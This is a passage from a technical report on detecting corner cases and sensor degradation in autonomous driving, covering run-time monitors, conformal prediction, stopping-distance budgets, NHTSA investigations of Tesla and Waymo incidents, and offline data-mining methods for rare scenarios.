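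Dario and colleagues tested the scheme on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. The monitors ran one after the other:

1. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with six permitted ranges, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees.
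2. The OOD monitor measured the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image. It rejected an image if any of these was extreme compared with the training data.
3. The error monitor stored the range of output values that the network had produced for correct detections in training and rejected detections outside it.

On the unaltered test images, the network made an error in 20.2 per cent of cases. The three monitors together caught 48 per cent of these errors, but they also rejected 39 per cent of the images that the network had handled correctly. Some of these rejections are deliberate, since the ODD monitor rejects images from forbidden positions even when the network finds the runway. The monitors rejected 41 per cent of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41 per cent of the errors. Their combined safety gain is nearly the sum of their individual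 gains. This would also be true of monitors that raised alarms at random, although the researchers take it as a sign that the three monitors complement each other.

They then altered the images with fog, noise and other effects. The next table shows some of their results converted to detection and false-alarm rates. A detection means that the monitor rejected an image with an error.

| Test images | Images with an error | OOD monitor: detection / false alarms | Error monitor: detection / false alarms |
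|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Dense fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% / 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

On unaltered images, the OOD monitor was hardly better than chance, and the error monitor was clearly better. In strong noise, where the network was wrong four times out of five, the error monitor missed 94 per cent of the errors, while the OOD monitor rejected every image. The OOD monitor in effect turns the network off under unfamiliar conditions. This is right in strong noise but wasteful in dense fog, where the network was still correct in 71 per cent of images. Both monitors missed frosted-glass blur of medium strength.

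The same order of checks would also suit road vehicles. A car has a satellite position, a map, a speed and often a rain sensor, so it can check part of its ODD before processing any image. Simple image statistics take almost no computing time and can reveal a failing camera even when the network's own scores cannot. It also makes sense to count each monitor's false rejections alongside the errors it catches, as Dario and colleagues do. They conclude that the monitors reject too much for a safety-critical system.

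However, the experiment provides little evidence about detecting lost cargo, because each test image contained exactly one runway and no unknown objects. A crate on the road would barely change the image's brightness or number of edges. A car needs a detector that works at the level of pixels or objects to find it, ideally one separate from the main perception network.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Dario and colleagues list among the options for error monitors, offers a guaranteed miss rate under a stated assumption. It turns the scores of almost any detector into a threshold with a known error rate. Developers usually calibrate it on ordinary data, but to limit misses they can apply the same calculation to a set of anomalies.

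Suppose a developer has $n$ objects that the detector should catch, none of which it saw in training, and wants to miss at most a share $\varepsilon$ of future ones. The developer runs the detector on all $n$, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the score in position

$$k = \lfloor \varepsilon\,(n+1) \rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Any object that reaches this score triggers an alarm.

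With 99 objects and a target of 5 per cent, $k$ is 5. If the five lowest scores are 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52 and 0.57, the threshold is 0.57. If the next object comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses it only if it ranks among the five lowest, so the chance of a miss is at most 5 per cent. This guarantee holds however poor the detector is, but it does not limit false alarms, and a poor detector will need such a low threshold that it raises alarms almost constantly.

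The miss rate is also an average over all objects. If 90 of every 100 objects are boxes and 10 are animals, a detector that catches every box and misses half of the animals still has a miss rate of 5 per cent.

The number of objects limits how low a miss rate a developer can guarantee. A guarantee of at most 5 per cent takes at least 19 objects, and one of at most 0.1 per cent takes at least 999. The objects must be separate, because several frames of the same crate are not independent cases. If each of the 13 scenes in Lost and Found counts as one case, the lowest miss rate the method could guarantee is 1 in 14, or about 7 per cent.

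The weak point is the assumption that the next object comes from the same source. Suppose a new kind of object, such as a sheet of grey insulation foam, appears on the road and the detector gives it a score below 0.57 in 60 per cent of encounters. The detector then misses this object 60 per cent of the time, and nobody could tell this from the calibration data. Hodge and colleagues use the term "closed-world assumption" for the underlying idea that training, test and operating data all follow one distribution. They list several conditions that violate it even for familiar objects, such as heavier fog than the designers expected, blurred cameras and worn sensor mountings.

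Some variants of conformal prediction are designed for changing conditions, but they need information that the car lacks. One kind gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions, so the developer has to know how the conditions have changed. Another adjusts the threshold after each error, but a car that has overlooked a crate may detect the error only when it hits the crate. A developer can therefore guarantee a miss rate only for objects like the ones already collected, under the conditions in which the cameras recorded them.

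## What can the vehicle do with an alarm, and what does a wrong one cost?

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle can respond in time. The vehicle can tolerate more false alarms if its response is mild, because slowing a little adds only seconds to a trip, while stopping in a fast lane can kill people. Road incidents since 2023 show failures at different steps between the camera and the brakes. In a series of Tesla crashes, warnings of poor visibility came too late or not at all. A Waymo robotaxi detected floodwater and slowed down, but still drove into it. Other Waymo cars held up traffic at traffic lights that were out while they waited for a remote answer.

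### Matching the response to the alarm

A vehicle can respond to an alarm in roughly five ways, each with different requirements for the detector. The most drastic is to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state a vehicle brings itself to when it cannot continue its trip safely.

| Response | What the detector has to provide | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | An early alarm and a rough position; the kind of object matters less | A few seconds, and braking by the cars behind |
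| Rely on other sensors | Which camera, or which part of its image, is unreliable | Little if the other sensors are good enough, otherwise a lower speed |
| Alert the driver | Enough warning time, and a reason the driver can grasp at once | Annoyance, and a driver who may ignore the next alert |
| Ask a remote operator | A question that a person can answer from the camera images while the car waits somewhere safe | A car that may block the road until the answer comes |
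| Reach a minimal risk condition | An alarm while the car can still perceive enough to find a safe place and drive there | An abandoned trip and a stopped vehicle near or in traffic |

A simple calculation shows why one threshold cannot serve all five. Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is true, $C_m$ the harm that the response prevents if it is, and $C_f$ the harm that the response causes if it is not. Responding is worthwhile when $p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_f$, or

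$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If hitting a crate is 1,000 times as harmful as slowing down briefly for nothing, the car should slow down whenever the probability of a crate exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. If a needless stop in the lane is a tenth as harmful as hitting the crate, the car should stop only when the probability exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. In the earlier example, only about 1 in 1,050 alarms was true, which is slightly too few to justify even slowing down.

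To apply this rule, the planner needs the probability that an alarm is true, which the alarm alone does not provide. Developers would have to estimate from recorded driving how often alarms with a given score are true. This is difficult because there are few true cases to count, which also makes anomalies hard to detect.

A car can also respond in stages, slowing gently at the first weak alarm and braking hard only if the evidence gets stronger as it approaches. Slowing from 120 to 80 km/h cuts its braking distance from 93 to 41 metres. The AESOP system of Sinha and colleagues similarly keeps several safe places within the vehicle's reach while a slow language model assesses the anomaly.

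### The time budget

A car that travels at speed $v$, starts to brake after a delay $t$ and then slows at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. The delay covers everything between the moment an object becomes visible and the moment the brakes take hold, including image processing, any wait for further frames and the planner's decision. The table assumes braking at 6 m/s², which is hard braking on a good surface.

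| Delay before braking | Distance to stop from 50 km/h | Distance to stop from 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 m | 93 m |
| 0.5 s | 23 m | 109 m |
| 1.2 s | 33 m | 133 m |
| 2.5 s | 51 m | 176 m |
| 5 s | 86 m | 259 m |
| 10 s | 155 m | 426 m |

Each half second of delay adds about 7 metres to the stopping distance at 50 km/h and 17 metres at 120 km/h. The 1.2-second delay is the typical human reaction time that Kaljavesi and colleagues allowed their second driving system. The 2.5-second delay is the longest of the vision-language monitor that Runwal and colleagues tested. That monitor could still help with an object 60 metres ahead in town, but on a motorway it would have to recognise the object from 176 metres away.

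An alarm that comes too late to prevent a collision can still reduce the impact speed. If a car at 120 km/h detects a crate 60 metres ahead and brakes at once, it hits the crate at 71 km/h. If it brakes half a second later, it hits the crate at 88 km/h.

Saving computing time does not help if it shortens the distance at which the detector works. Suppose a camera has a 50-degree field of view and an image 2,048 pixels wide, and the detector needs an object to be at least 10 pixels wide. A crate half a metre wide reaches that size at 110 metres, which is just enough distance to stop from 120 km/h with half a second of delay. If engineers shrink the image to 640 pixels to speed up the detector, as de Martino and colleagues did, the crate reaches 10 pixels only at 34 metres. Even if the smaller image saved 0.2 seconds, or 7 metres of travel at that speed, the car would be about 75 metres closer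 to the crate when it became detectable.

### When a driver has to take over

With driver assistance, the last part of the delay is human. To let the driver stop before an obstacle, the alert has to come at least

$$T = t_r + \frac{v}{2a}$$

seconds before the car would reach it at unchanged speed, where $t_r$ is the time the driver needs to start braking. The second term is 1.2 seconds at 50 km/h and 2.8 seconds at 120 km/h. A driver who reacts in 1.2 seconds therefore needs 4 seconds of warning on the motorway, and one who takes 5 seconds needs almost 8.

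A reaction time of 1.2 seconds applies only to a driver who is already watching the road. A driver looking at a phone must first look up and work out what is wrong, and a Level 3 driver may have been reading for half an hour. Fog and glare also impair the driver's own view, so even a prompt reaction may be wrong.

Complaints about needless braking give a rough idea of how quickly Level 2 drivers can intervene. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), a notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that episodes typically last one to three seconds and are overridden by the driver with the accelerator. But sudden braking gets the driver's attention by itself and has an obvious remedy, while a camera that gradually loses its view gives no such signal.

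In the worst case, no one takes over. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes a crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026, in which a Tesla drove through a marked freeway closure and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active, so the crash is not yet evidence about the software. If the driver's account is right, an alert would have had to wake him before he could take over.

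### What needless braking and stopping cost

NHTSA's inquiry into needless braking, which drivers call "phantom braking", provides the largest body of field evidence on false alarms. It covered 695,000 Teslas from model years 2021 and 2022 and about 25,900 incidents drawn from complaints and company data. The car typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) at highway speed with nothing ahead of it, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the inquiry in June 2026 because of the "low demonstrated hazard". It added that closing the inquiry did not amount to finding that no safety defect exists.

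The geometry helps explain why so many incidents led to no crash. If the car behind copies the braking after a delay $\tau$, the gap between the two cars shrinks by

$$\Delta v \cdot \tau,$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed that the first car loses. With a delay of 1.2 seconds, a loss of 10 to 20 mph costs 5 to 11 metres. At 120 km/h, a driver who follows one second behind has a gap of 33 metres, so there is room to spare. If the first car brakes to a standstill from 120 km/h, the gap shrinks by 40 metres and the cars collide.

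The result may not apply to driverless cars. These Teslas never stopped completely, and their drivers could cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator. A robotaxi that brakes for a shadow has nobody on board to override it and may slow further or stop.

Stopping in a live lane is far more dangerous. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*, which relays reporting by Electrek, describes two cases from October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. In each, a Tesla was standing still on a freeway at night when a truck or pickup hit it, and a driver died. Driver assistance had been engaged shortly before both crashes. Tesla redacted the crash narratives as confidential, so the reason for the stops is unknown. It could have been phantom braking, or the driver may have fallen ill or asleep and the system stopped the car because nobody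 responded. In the second case, the stop was a deliberate safety measure carried out in the wrong place.

In early 2022, Tesla released software updates to reduce needless braking. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Fading publicity may explain part of the decline, because complaints had also risen around recalls and press coverage. If engineers reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, the system can also miss more real hazards. NHTSA asked Tesla about this trade-off in its investigation of crashes in poor visibility.

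### Tesla: warnings that came too late

Tesla's FSD uses only cameras to perceive the road. In mid-2021 Tesla began to remove radar from the system and added a monitor it calls degradation detection. This monitor is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver, who is the only fallback.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024, after four reported crashes. Its opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), described the problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By March 2026, NHTSA was describing it more specifically, as a failure to detect that the cameras were degraded and to warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

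In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

This points to perception more than planning. The driving system failed to detect a vehicle, and the monitor, which used the same cameras, failed to detect the cause or detected it too late. A second type of sensor might have detected the vehicle through the dust, but the car had none after radar was removed. The notices do not distinguish crashes in which the monitor detected nothing from those in which it alerted the driver late. A lower threshold may be enough to fix late alerts, but a monitor that detects nothing needs better evidence.

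Tesla began to develop an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This estimate implies that the update would probably have changed nothing in the other six.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall. The notice opening the analysis, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and extends the concern about the original monitor to the updated one. At that point NHTSA did not know which cars had received the update, and it was also examining six more recent incidents.

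Nine crashes in a fleet of over three million cars show that the monitor can fail, but its detection rate is unknown because nobody has counted how often the cameras were impaired, or how often an alert came in time and the driver took over. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for such crashes, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

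The regulator asked for the missing figures in July 2026. Much of NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) amounts to a time budget. Tesla has to state how long the system takes from the moment an obstruction comes into view until it recognises the problem, from there until it alerts the driver, and from the alert until it disengages. The letter also requests:

- the thresholds of two versions of the monitor, with their counts of true and false alarms and of true and false all-clears;
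- every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether it led to more misses;
- the reasons for a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime;
- test data on how fast drivers react when they have to intervene;
- all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

The change to the alert shows how a developer can weaken a warning without altering the detector. A silent yellow message makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver who is looking elsewhere may miss a real warning. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It also asks Tesla to justify public claims such as Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla had until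 12 August 2026 to respond.

Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" removes the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA has requested the technical description and the test results. Even if the technique works for glare, it may not help with fog or dust, which keep light from the vehicle ahead from reaching the camera.

Tesla also points to its overall crash record. According to *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), published by the enthusiast site Teslarati, the company reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. These averages cover all conditions and include every time an attentive driver prevented a crash. They could be accurate even if the monitor works poorly in dust, because so little of the driving happens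 in dust.

### Waymo: the car that detected the water

On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road in San Antonio. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), states that the vehicle "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept it into a creek, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo recalled the driving system in all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles.

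The filing describes the defect as one in the vehicle's response. On faster roads, the vehicle may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. A car at 64 km/h needs about 36 metres to stop, including half a second of delay, so braking distance alone need not have prevented a stop. But the filing does not give the distance at which the vehicle detected the water.

Perception may still have contributed. "Potentially untraversable" does not specify how sure the system was or whether it could judge the depth. A puddle and a flooded dip can look much alike from the surface, and a car that stopped for every puddle could hardly drive in rain. Waymo left the field for the cause blank. One possible explanation for the restriction to faster roads is that the planner gave too much weight to the danger of stopping in fast traffic compared with the danger of the water. Waymo's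 vehicles carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and the filing does not specify which of them detected the water. There was no human on board to take over.

Some press coverage got the defect wrong. WFTV's *Software flaw causes Waymo vehicles to misidentify floodwater as road* (2026) reports that the software mistakes floodwater for asphalt, which contradicts Waymo's account of the April incident. The report also quotes an Atlanta passenger whose car drove into flooded streets twice during one ride and slowed less than she expected. Her account doesn't show whether the car missed the water or detected it and classified it as passable.

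As a first remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) on the day of the incident. It changed the maps and tightened its weather rules so that cars would avoid faster roads when and where flooding was likely. These changes did not alter how the cars responded to water. NHTSA acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noting that the final remedy was still under development and requiring an amended report.

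A month later, a storm in Atlanta showed the limits of this approach. Waymo told the newspaper AJC (2026) that the streets had flooded before the weather service issued a flash flood advisory, one of the inputs to Waymo's weather monitoring. Waymo did not answer the paper's question about floods without a weather cause, such as a burst water main. A restricted ODD protects the car only if there is advance warning of the hazard. Otherwise, the car still has to detect the water and respond correctly.

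One Atlanta passenger told AJC that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. A minimal risk condition is only as safe as the place where the car stops, and the car has to assess that place with the same perception system and under the same conditions that made it give up the trip. Waymo said in a statement carried by Quartz (2026) that another car, which was empty, "encountered a flooded road and stopped" in the same storm. Transport Topics reports that this car drove into the flooded road and got stuck. Both accounts can be true if the car stopped after it had entered the water.

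Other Waymo recalls also involve the step from recognition to action. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars stopped for school buses but moved off too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes driving at speed through freeway construction zones to wrong priorities, failure to recognise the zone, or both. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that after further incidents with closed lanes, Waymo again restricted the ODD and took its cars off freeways altogether.

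### Waymo: waiting for an answer in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars that stopped abruptly with their hazard lights on and did not cross the junction. Others stood in the middle of junctions, and drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo published its explanation a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that this is the safest choice. On that Saturday they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. A sharp rise in requests created a backlog, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution during its early deployment, when the fleet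 was smaller.

In this account, the weak point was the human fallback, which worked for single requests but was overwhelmed when many arrived at once. Neither perception nor planning failed outright. The cars were designed to recognise a dark light and had a rule for it, which they evidently applied thousands of times. Waymo does not mention a sensor fault. Only a camera can detect whether a lamp is lit, so lidar and radar could not have settled the question.

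Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten operators each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 per minute. At 5 requests per minute, a car rarely waits. If a power cut raises demand to 30 requests per minute, the queue grows by 10 cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. A developer who plans the number of operators from average demand assumes that cars need help independently of each other, but a power cut, a flood or a software update can affect the whole fleet at once.

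The harm from an unanswered request also depends on where the car waits. At the kerb, a delay of several minutes harms nobody, but in a junction it blocks traffic in every direction and may hold up a fire engine. It would therefore help if the car sent its request before entering the junction, which requires detecting the dark traffic light early enough.

According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so operators might have had to free particular cars first. This is hard if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

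As a remedy, Waymo plans to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This is statistically sound. A single dark light might be a perception error, such as a lamp the camera cannot make out against the sun. A power cut is far more likely when the last three junctions were dark too and the utility has reported an outage, so confirmation from remote staff adds little. But fewer requests for confirmation also give staff fewer chances to catch a real mistake. The resulting loss of safety depends on how often staff had corrected the cars, a figure that Waymo's account does not include.

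## What can be found in recorded data that the vehicle cannot find while driving?

Engineers can search recorded data for cases that become clear only in later frames, that only a slow model recognises, or that a person has to judge. They can also review far more false alarms than any passenger would accept. But they can only search what the vehicles recorded, and most search methods rely on the output of a perception system, so offline search still misses some of the cases that run-time detection misses.

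### Advantages of working offline

Recorded data lets engineers and software use later frames to interpret earlier ones. Suppose a dark patch appears on the road 80 metres ahead. A detector in the car has to score it immediately, but an engineer with the recording can skip forward three seconds, see that it is a scrap of tyre, and label it in all the earlier frames, including those where it was only a few pixels wide. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracks objects backwards through a recording to recover the first moments of a track, which are easier to link from later frames.

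Engineers can use much larger models on recorded data because there is no deadline. The obstacle detector SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image, which is too slow for a car. Checking one frame per second from an hour of video could take it 7.7 hours on one graphics card, or under five minutes on a hundred. Cao and colleagues use a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters to answer questions about recorded images, such as whether a vehicle carries cargo.

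Offline software can check the camera network's output against data from other sensors and other drives. If a test vehicle's lidar measured a solid object where the camera network labelled road, the software can flag a probable miss without human help, even if the production car will have no lidar. A recording of the same street from the day before can show that a dark patch was already there and is just repaired asphalt. Comparing drives in this way helps identify false alarms that persist over many frames.

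People can also review the output, which makes even very large numbers of false alarms manageable. The 30,000 false alarms per anomalous object in the earlier example form about 6,000 episodes if each alarm has an 80 per cent chance of continuing in the next frame. A reviewer who dismisses each episode in five seconds would spend a little over eight hours per object. This is expensive but feasible, whereas a car that braked 72 times an hour without cause would be unusable.

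### The work cycle

Offline detection is part of a cycle that developers repeat for each version of the perception system.

1. **Record.** Test vehicles or customers' cars store camera images, other sensor data and the car's own movements.
2. **Score.** A detector, a database query or a second model marks the clips that may contain a corner case.
3. **Rank.** Software sorts the clips and removes near-duplicates, so that reviewers do not see the same crate thirty times.
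4. **Review.** People discard the false alarms.
5. **Label.** Annotators mark the objects that the network should have recognised.
6. **Retrain.** Engineers add the cases to the training data and often show them to the network more frequently than they occur on the road.
7. **Test again.** Engineers test the new network on cases they kept out of training and on ordinary driving, because it may have become worse at something else.

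The last step often needs new test data as well, because better detection of cyclists at night cannot raise the score on a test set that contains none. In *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (2020), human experts and an algorithm each chose 19,000 images from two million taken at night, to improve the detection of pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers held back a tenth of each newly labelled set for testing, because their existing test set did not seem to capture all real conditions.

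Labelling can take more work than any other step. For *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), annotators inspected all 423,798 images from 11 existing driving datasets for 90 rare kinds of objects and scenes, such as wheelchairs, deer and snow. The project took eight months. Annotators spent more than a minute per image on average, or over 7,000 hours in total, which is about four person-years. Each image was also reviewed at least twice.

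Embacher and colleagues avoided using an automatic filter, which would have saved most of this work, because it can discard the hard cases. Even in a collection of this size, some of the 90 classes appear fewer than 50 times.

### From six million miles to two thousand

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, for testing end-to-end driving networks in rare situations. To find these clips, Waymo's software searched its driving logs with rules for situations such as construction zones, cut-ins, debris, animals on the road, flooded roads and cyclists losing control nearby. The rules relied on labels that Waymo's perception software had generated for the recordings. A large vision-language model also searched the database for certain rare objects. Waymo published how much its filtering removed.

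The researchers measured the yield on one recent set of logs:

| Stage | Miles | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| After the automatic search | 6,888 | 0.1% |
| After human review, which kept 30% | about 2,070 | 0.03% |

At an average of 25 mph, watching all of this driving would take about 256,000 hours, or 128 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. Watching only what the automatic search selected would take about 276 hours. The search therefore makes the job feasible, even though people reject seven out of every ten miles it returns.

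Xu and colleagues present 0.03 per cent as the frequency of such situations, but this is the share that the search found and reviewers accepted. The case study gives no count of what the search missed in the other 99.9 per cent, so the true share could be higher. The criteria also include situations that are hard for the planner but not necessarily new to the perception system, such as merging on a freeway or meeting a group of cyclists. Corner cases for perception could therefore be rarer or more common than this figure suggests.

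Raters label these clips with hindsight. They first watch the whole clip to understand what happened, then go back to the earliest frame in which the critical event is visible and write down why they chose it. A car has to recognise the event in that frame without seeing the frames that follow.

### Ranking by anomaly score

An anomaly detector can rank recordings without anyone specifying what to look for. Porsche's *Identifying corner cases* describes a variational autoencoder, a variant of the image-rebuilding networks described earlier, that searches video and other vehicle data from test drives. It takes a few minutes to analyse about 10,000 km of driving and returns about five corner cases. In one, a driver assistance system had misclassified the edge of some snow as a lane boundary and moved the car sideways. Developers used such recordings to make the lane departure function less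 prone to errors in snow.

Porsche claims a saving in working time of well over 99 per cent compared with manual review, but gives no miss rate with this figure. The five cases found in 10,000 km might be nearly all there were or a small fraction, depending on the threshold.

The system found especially many cases in Sweden and Finland, partly because of snow. If snow is new to the model, ranking by novelty can fill the top of the list with snow scenes and push a single lost mattress far down. Engineers can reduce this problem by grouping similar results and reviewing a few from each group. The grouping needs care, because a mattress on a snowy street may end up in the snow group, where reviewers could miss it.

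### Letting the model choose its training data

In active learning, the current model helps choose which unlabelled recordings people should label next. The simplest rule selects the images with the most uncertain predictions, for example those with the highest entropy. This rule misses confident errors, so a sofa that the network confidently labelled as a car would end up near the bottom of the list. Another rule, coreset selection, picks images that differ as much as possible from each other, regardless of the model's confidence.

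Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, propose a method called MOSAIC that estimates how much each kind of recording improves driving. They first divide the recordings into groups, by city in their main comparison. Small pilot runs then show how the driving score rises as they add clips from one group, and they fit a curve to the result:

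$$\Delta U_i(n) = a_i\left(1 - e^{-n/\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of clips added from group $i$, $a_i$ is the most the group can contribute, and $\tau_i$ determines how slowly its benefit runs out. MOSAIC then picks clips one at a time, always from the group with the highest expected gain for the next clip.

For example, suppose clips of city streets can add up to 4 points with $\tau = 500$, and clips of curvy suburban roads can add up to 2 points with $\tau = 100$. The first suburban clip adds about 0.02 points and the first city clip about 0.008, so the method starts with suburban clips. After about 92 of them, another suburban clip adds only about as much as the first city clip, and the method begins to draw on both.

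One of the two MOSAIC experiments started with 1,000 ten-second clips and added between 250 and 8,000 more, selected from a pool of 31,539. MOSAIC did better than baselines that included random, uncertainty and coreset selection, while using up to 80 per cent less data. With 42 per cent fewer clips, it matched the score from training on the full data.

These results are for a planner's average driving score and may not carry over to perception. The method can also miss corner cases because it values a recording by how much it improves the score on a validation set. If that set contains no lost cargo, recordings of lost cargo appear worthless, and the method will select few of them.

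### Turning expert knowledge into queries

Experts can write search rules for the many situations they already know cause trouble for cameras. In *A Semi-Automated Corner Case Detection and Evaluation Pipeline*, Tülleners, Moers and colleagues (2023) started with a spreadsheet of such situations and their causes, and translated seven of the situations into a machine-readable form. They defined a traffic jam, for instance, as at least ten vehicles driving slowly in the same direction as the test car. A script then searched for matches in the validation part of nuScenes, a public dataset whose objects people have already labelled.

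The seven rules matched about 32,000 of 122,778 labelled objects and 83 of 150 drives. Corner cases are supposed to be rare, so matching more than half of the drives shows that the rules were too broad. Two of the rules searched for rain, which nuScenes records only in short free-text descriptions. A search for "rain" also finds "no rain". Language software reduced these false matches, but a match still counted the whole drive.

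The researchers then checked which matched objects a detection network had missed. On average, it missed 57 per cent of them. They had expected about 50 per cent because the network performs poorly on nuScenes as a whole, but that figure is a rough guess from an overall score, not a measured miss rate. The small difference suggests that the rules selected objects that were only slightly harder than average. The check is useful because it separates the situations that experts consider difficult from those that are difficult for a given network.

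The rule for people in wheelchairs matched nothing in the data, which is also useful because it shows developers what they need to record. An anomaly detector cannot reveal such a gap because it only ranks what is in the data.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduces the nuPlan driving dataset, applies rules on a larger scale. Software first computes simple facts for every moment of driving, such as the car's speed or whether a vehicle occupies two lanes. Database queries then combine these facts into 73 types of scenario. The team checked 100 examples of each type by hand and refined or discarded queries with too many wrong results. This puts precision before completeness, which suits a benchmark, but in a safety search a discarded query could mean that nobody looks for that situation.

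### Searching in plain language

Language models can now write the queries used to search recorded data. In *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025), an engineer can ask for "all cars accelerating while changing lanes", and a language model turns the request into a short program built from predefined functions, such as "turning" or "changing lanes". The program then searches the objects that perception software has tracked through the recording.

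The test used 1,000 drives, each 15 to 20 seconds long, and 10,000 pairs of a drive and a description. In 2,000 of the pairs, the described situation did not occur in the drive. The score, HOTA-Temporal, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a method finds the right objects at the right moments.

| Search method | Source of the object tracks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Return every object of the class named in the request | Perception software | 19.2 |
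| Compare each object's image with the text | Perception software | 17.2 |
| Program written by a language model | Perception software | 50.1 |
| Program written by a language model | Human annotators | 64.8 |

Comparing single images with the text worked less well than using only the object class from the request, probably because a cropped image of a car does not show what the car is doing or how it relates to others. Replacing the software's tracks with human-labeled tracks raised the score by about 15 points. Most of the remaining errors come from the program, for example when the language model reverses "bicycle in front of the car" and "car in front of the bicycle", or when no function exists for weather or lighting.

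The dependence on tracks matters most for corner cases. *SMc2f* (Chen and Greer, 2026) points out that the program never processes the camera images. If the perception software labelled a crate as road, the crate has no track, so no query can return it.

Newer systems process the images again. Cao and colleagues added functions that query a vision-language model about things missing from the tracks, such as traffic lights, road surface and attached cargo. Together with more robust versions of the older functions, these raised the score on the validation drives from 24.0 to 31.5. They also had the language model run its program on real recordings, read a summary of the results and correct its mistakes. For instance, a program that returned nothing from most drives might contain too strict a limit. These corrections raised the score to 34.0, and rewording the requests raised it to 35.0.

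Their system came third in the 2026 competition for this task, with 36.4 points. The winner scored 38.5, and the original program-writing method scored 26.3 on the same test. Davidson and colleagues had reported 50.1 for that method a year earlier, so scores from the two years are not comparable.

*Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to check each result and delete it if the images did not show the event. The system scored 27.9, only slightly above the original method. This check can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover events that the program missed.

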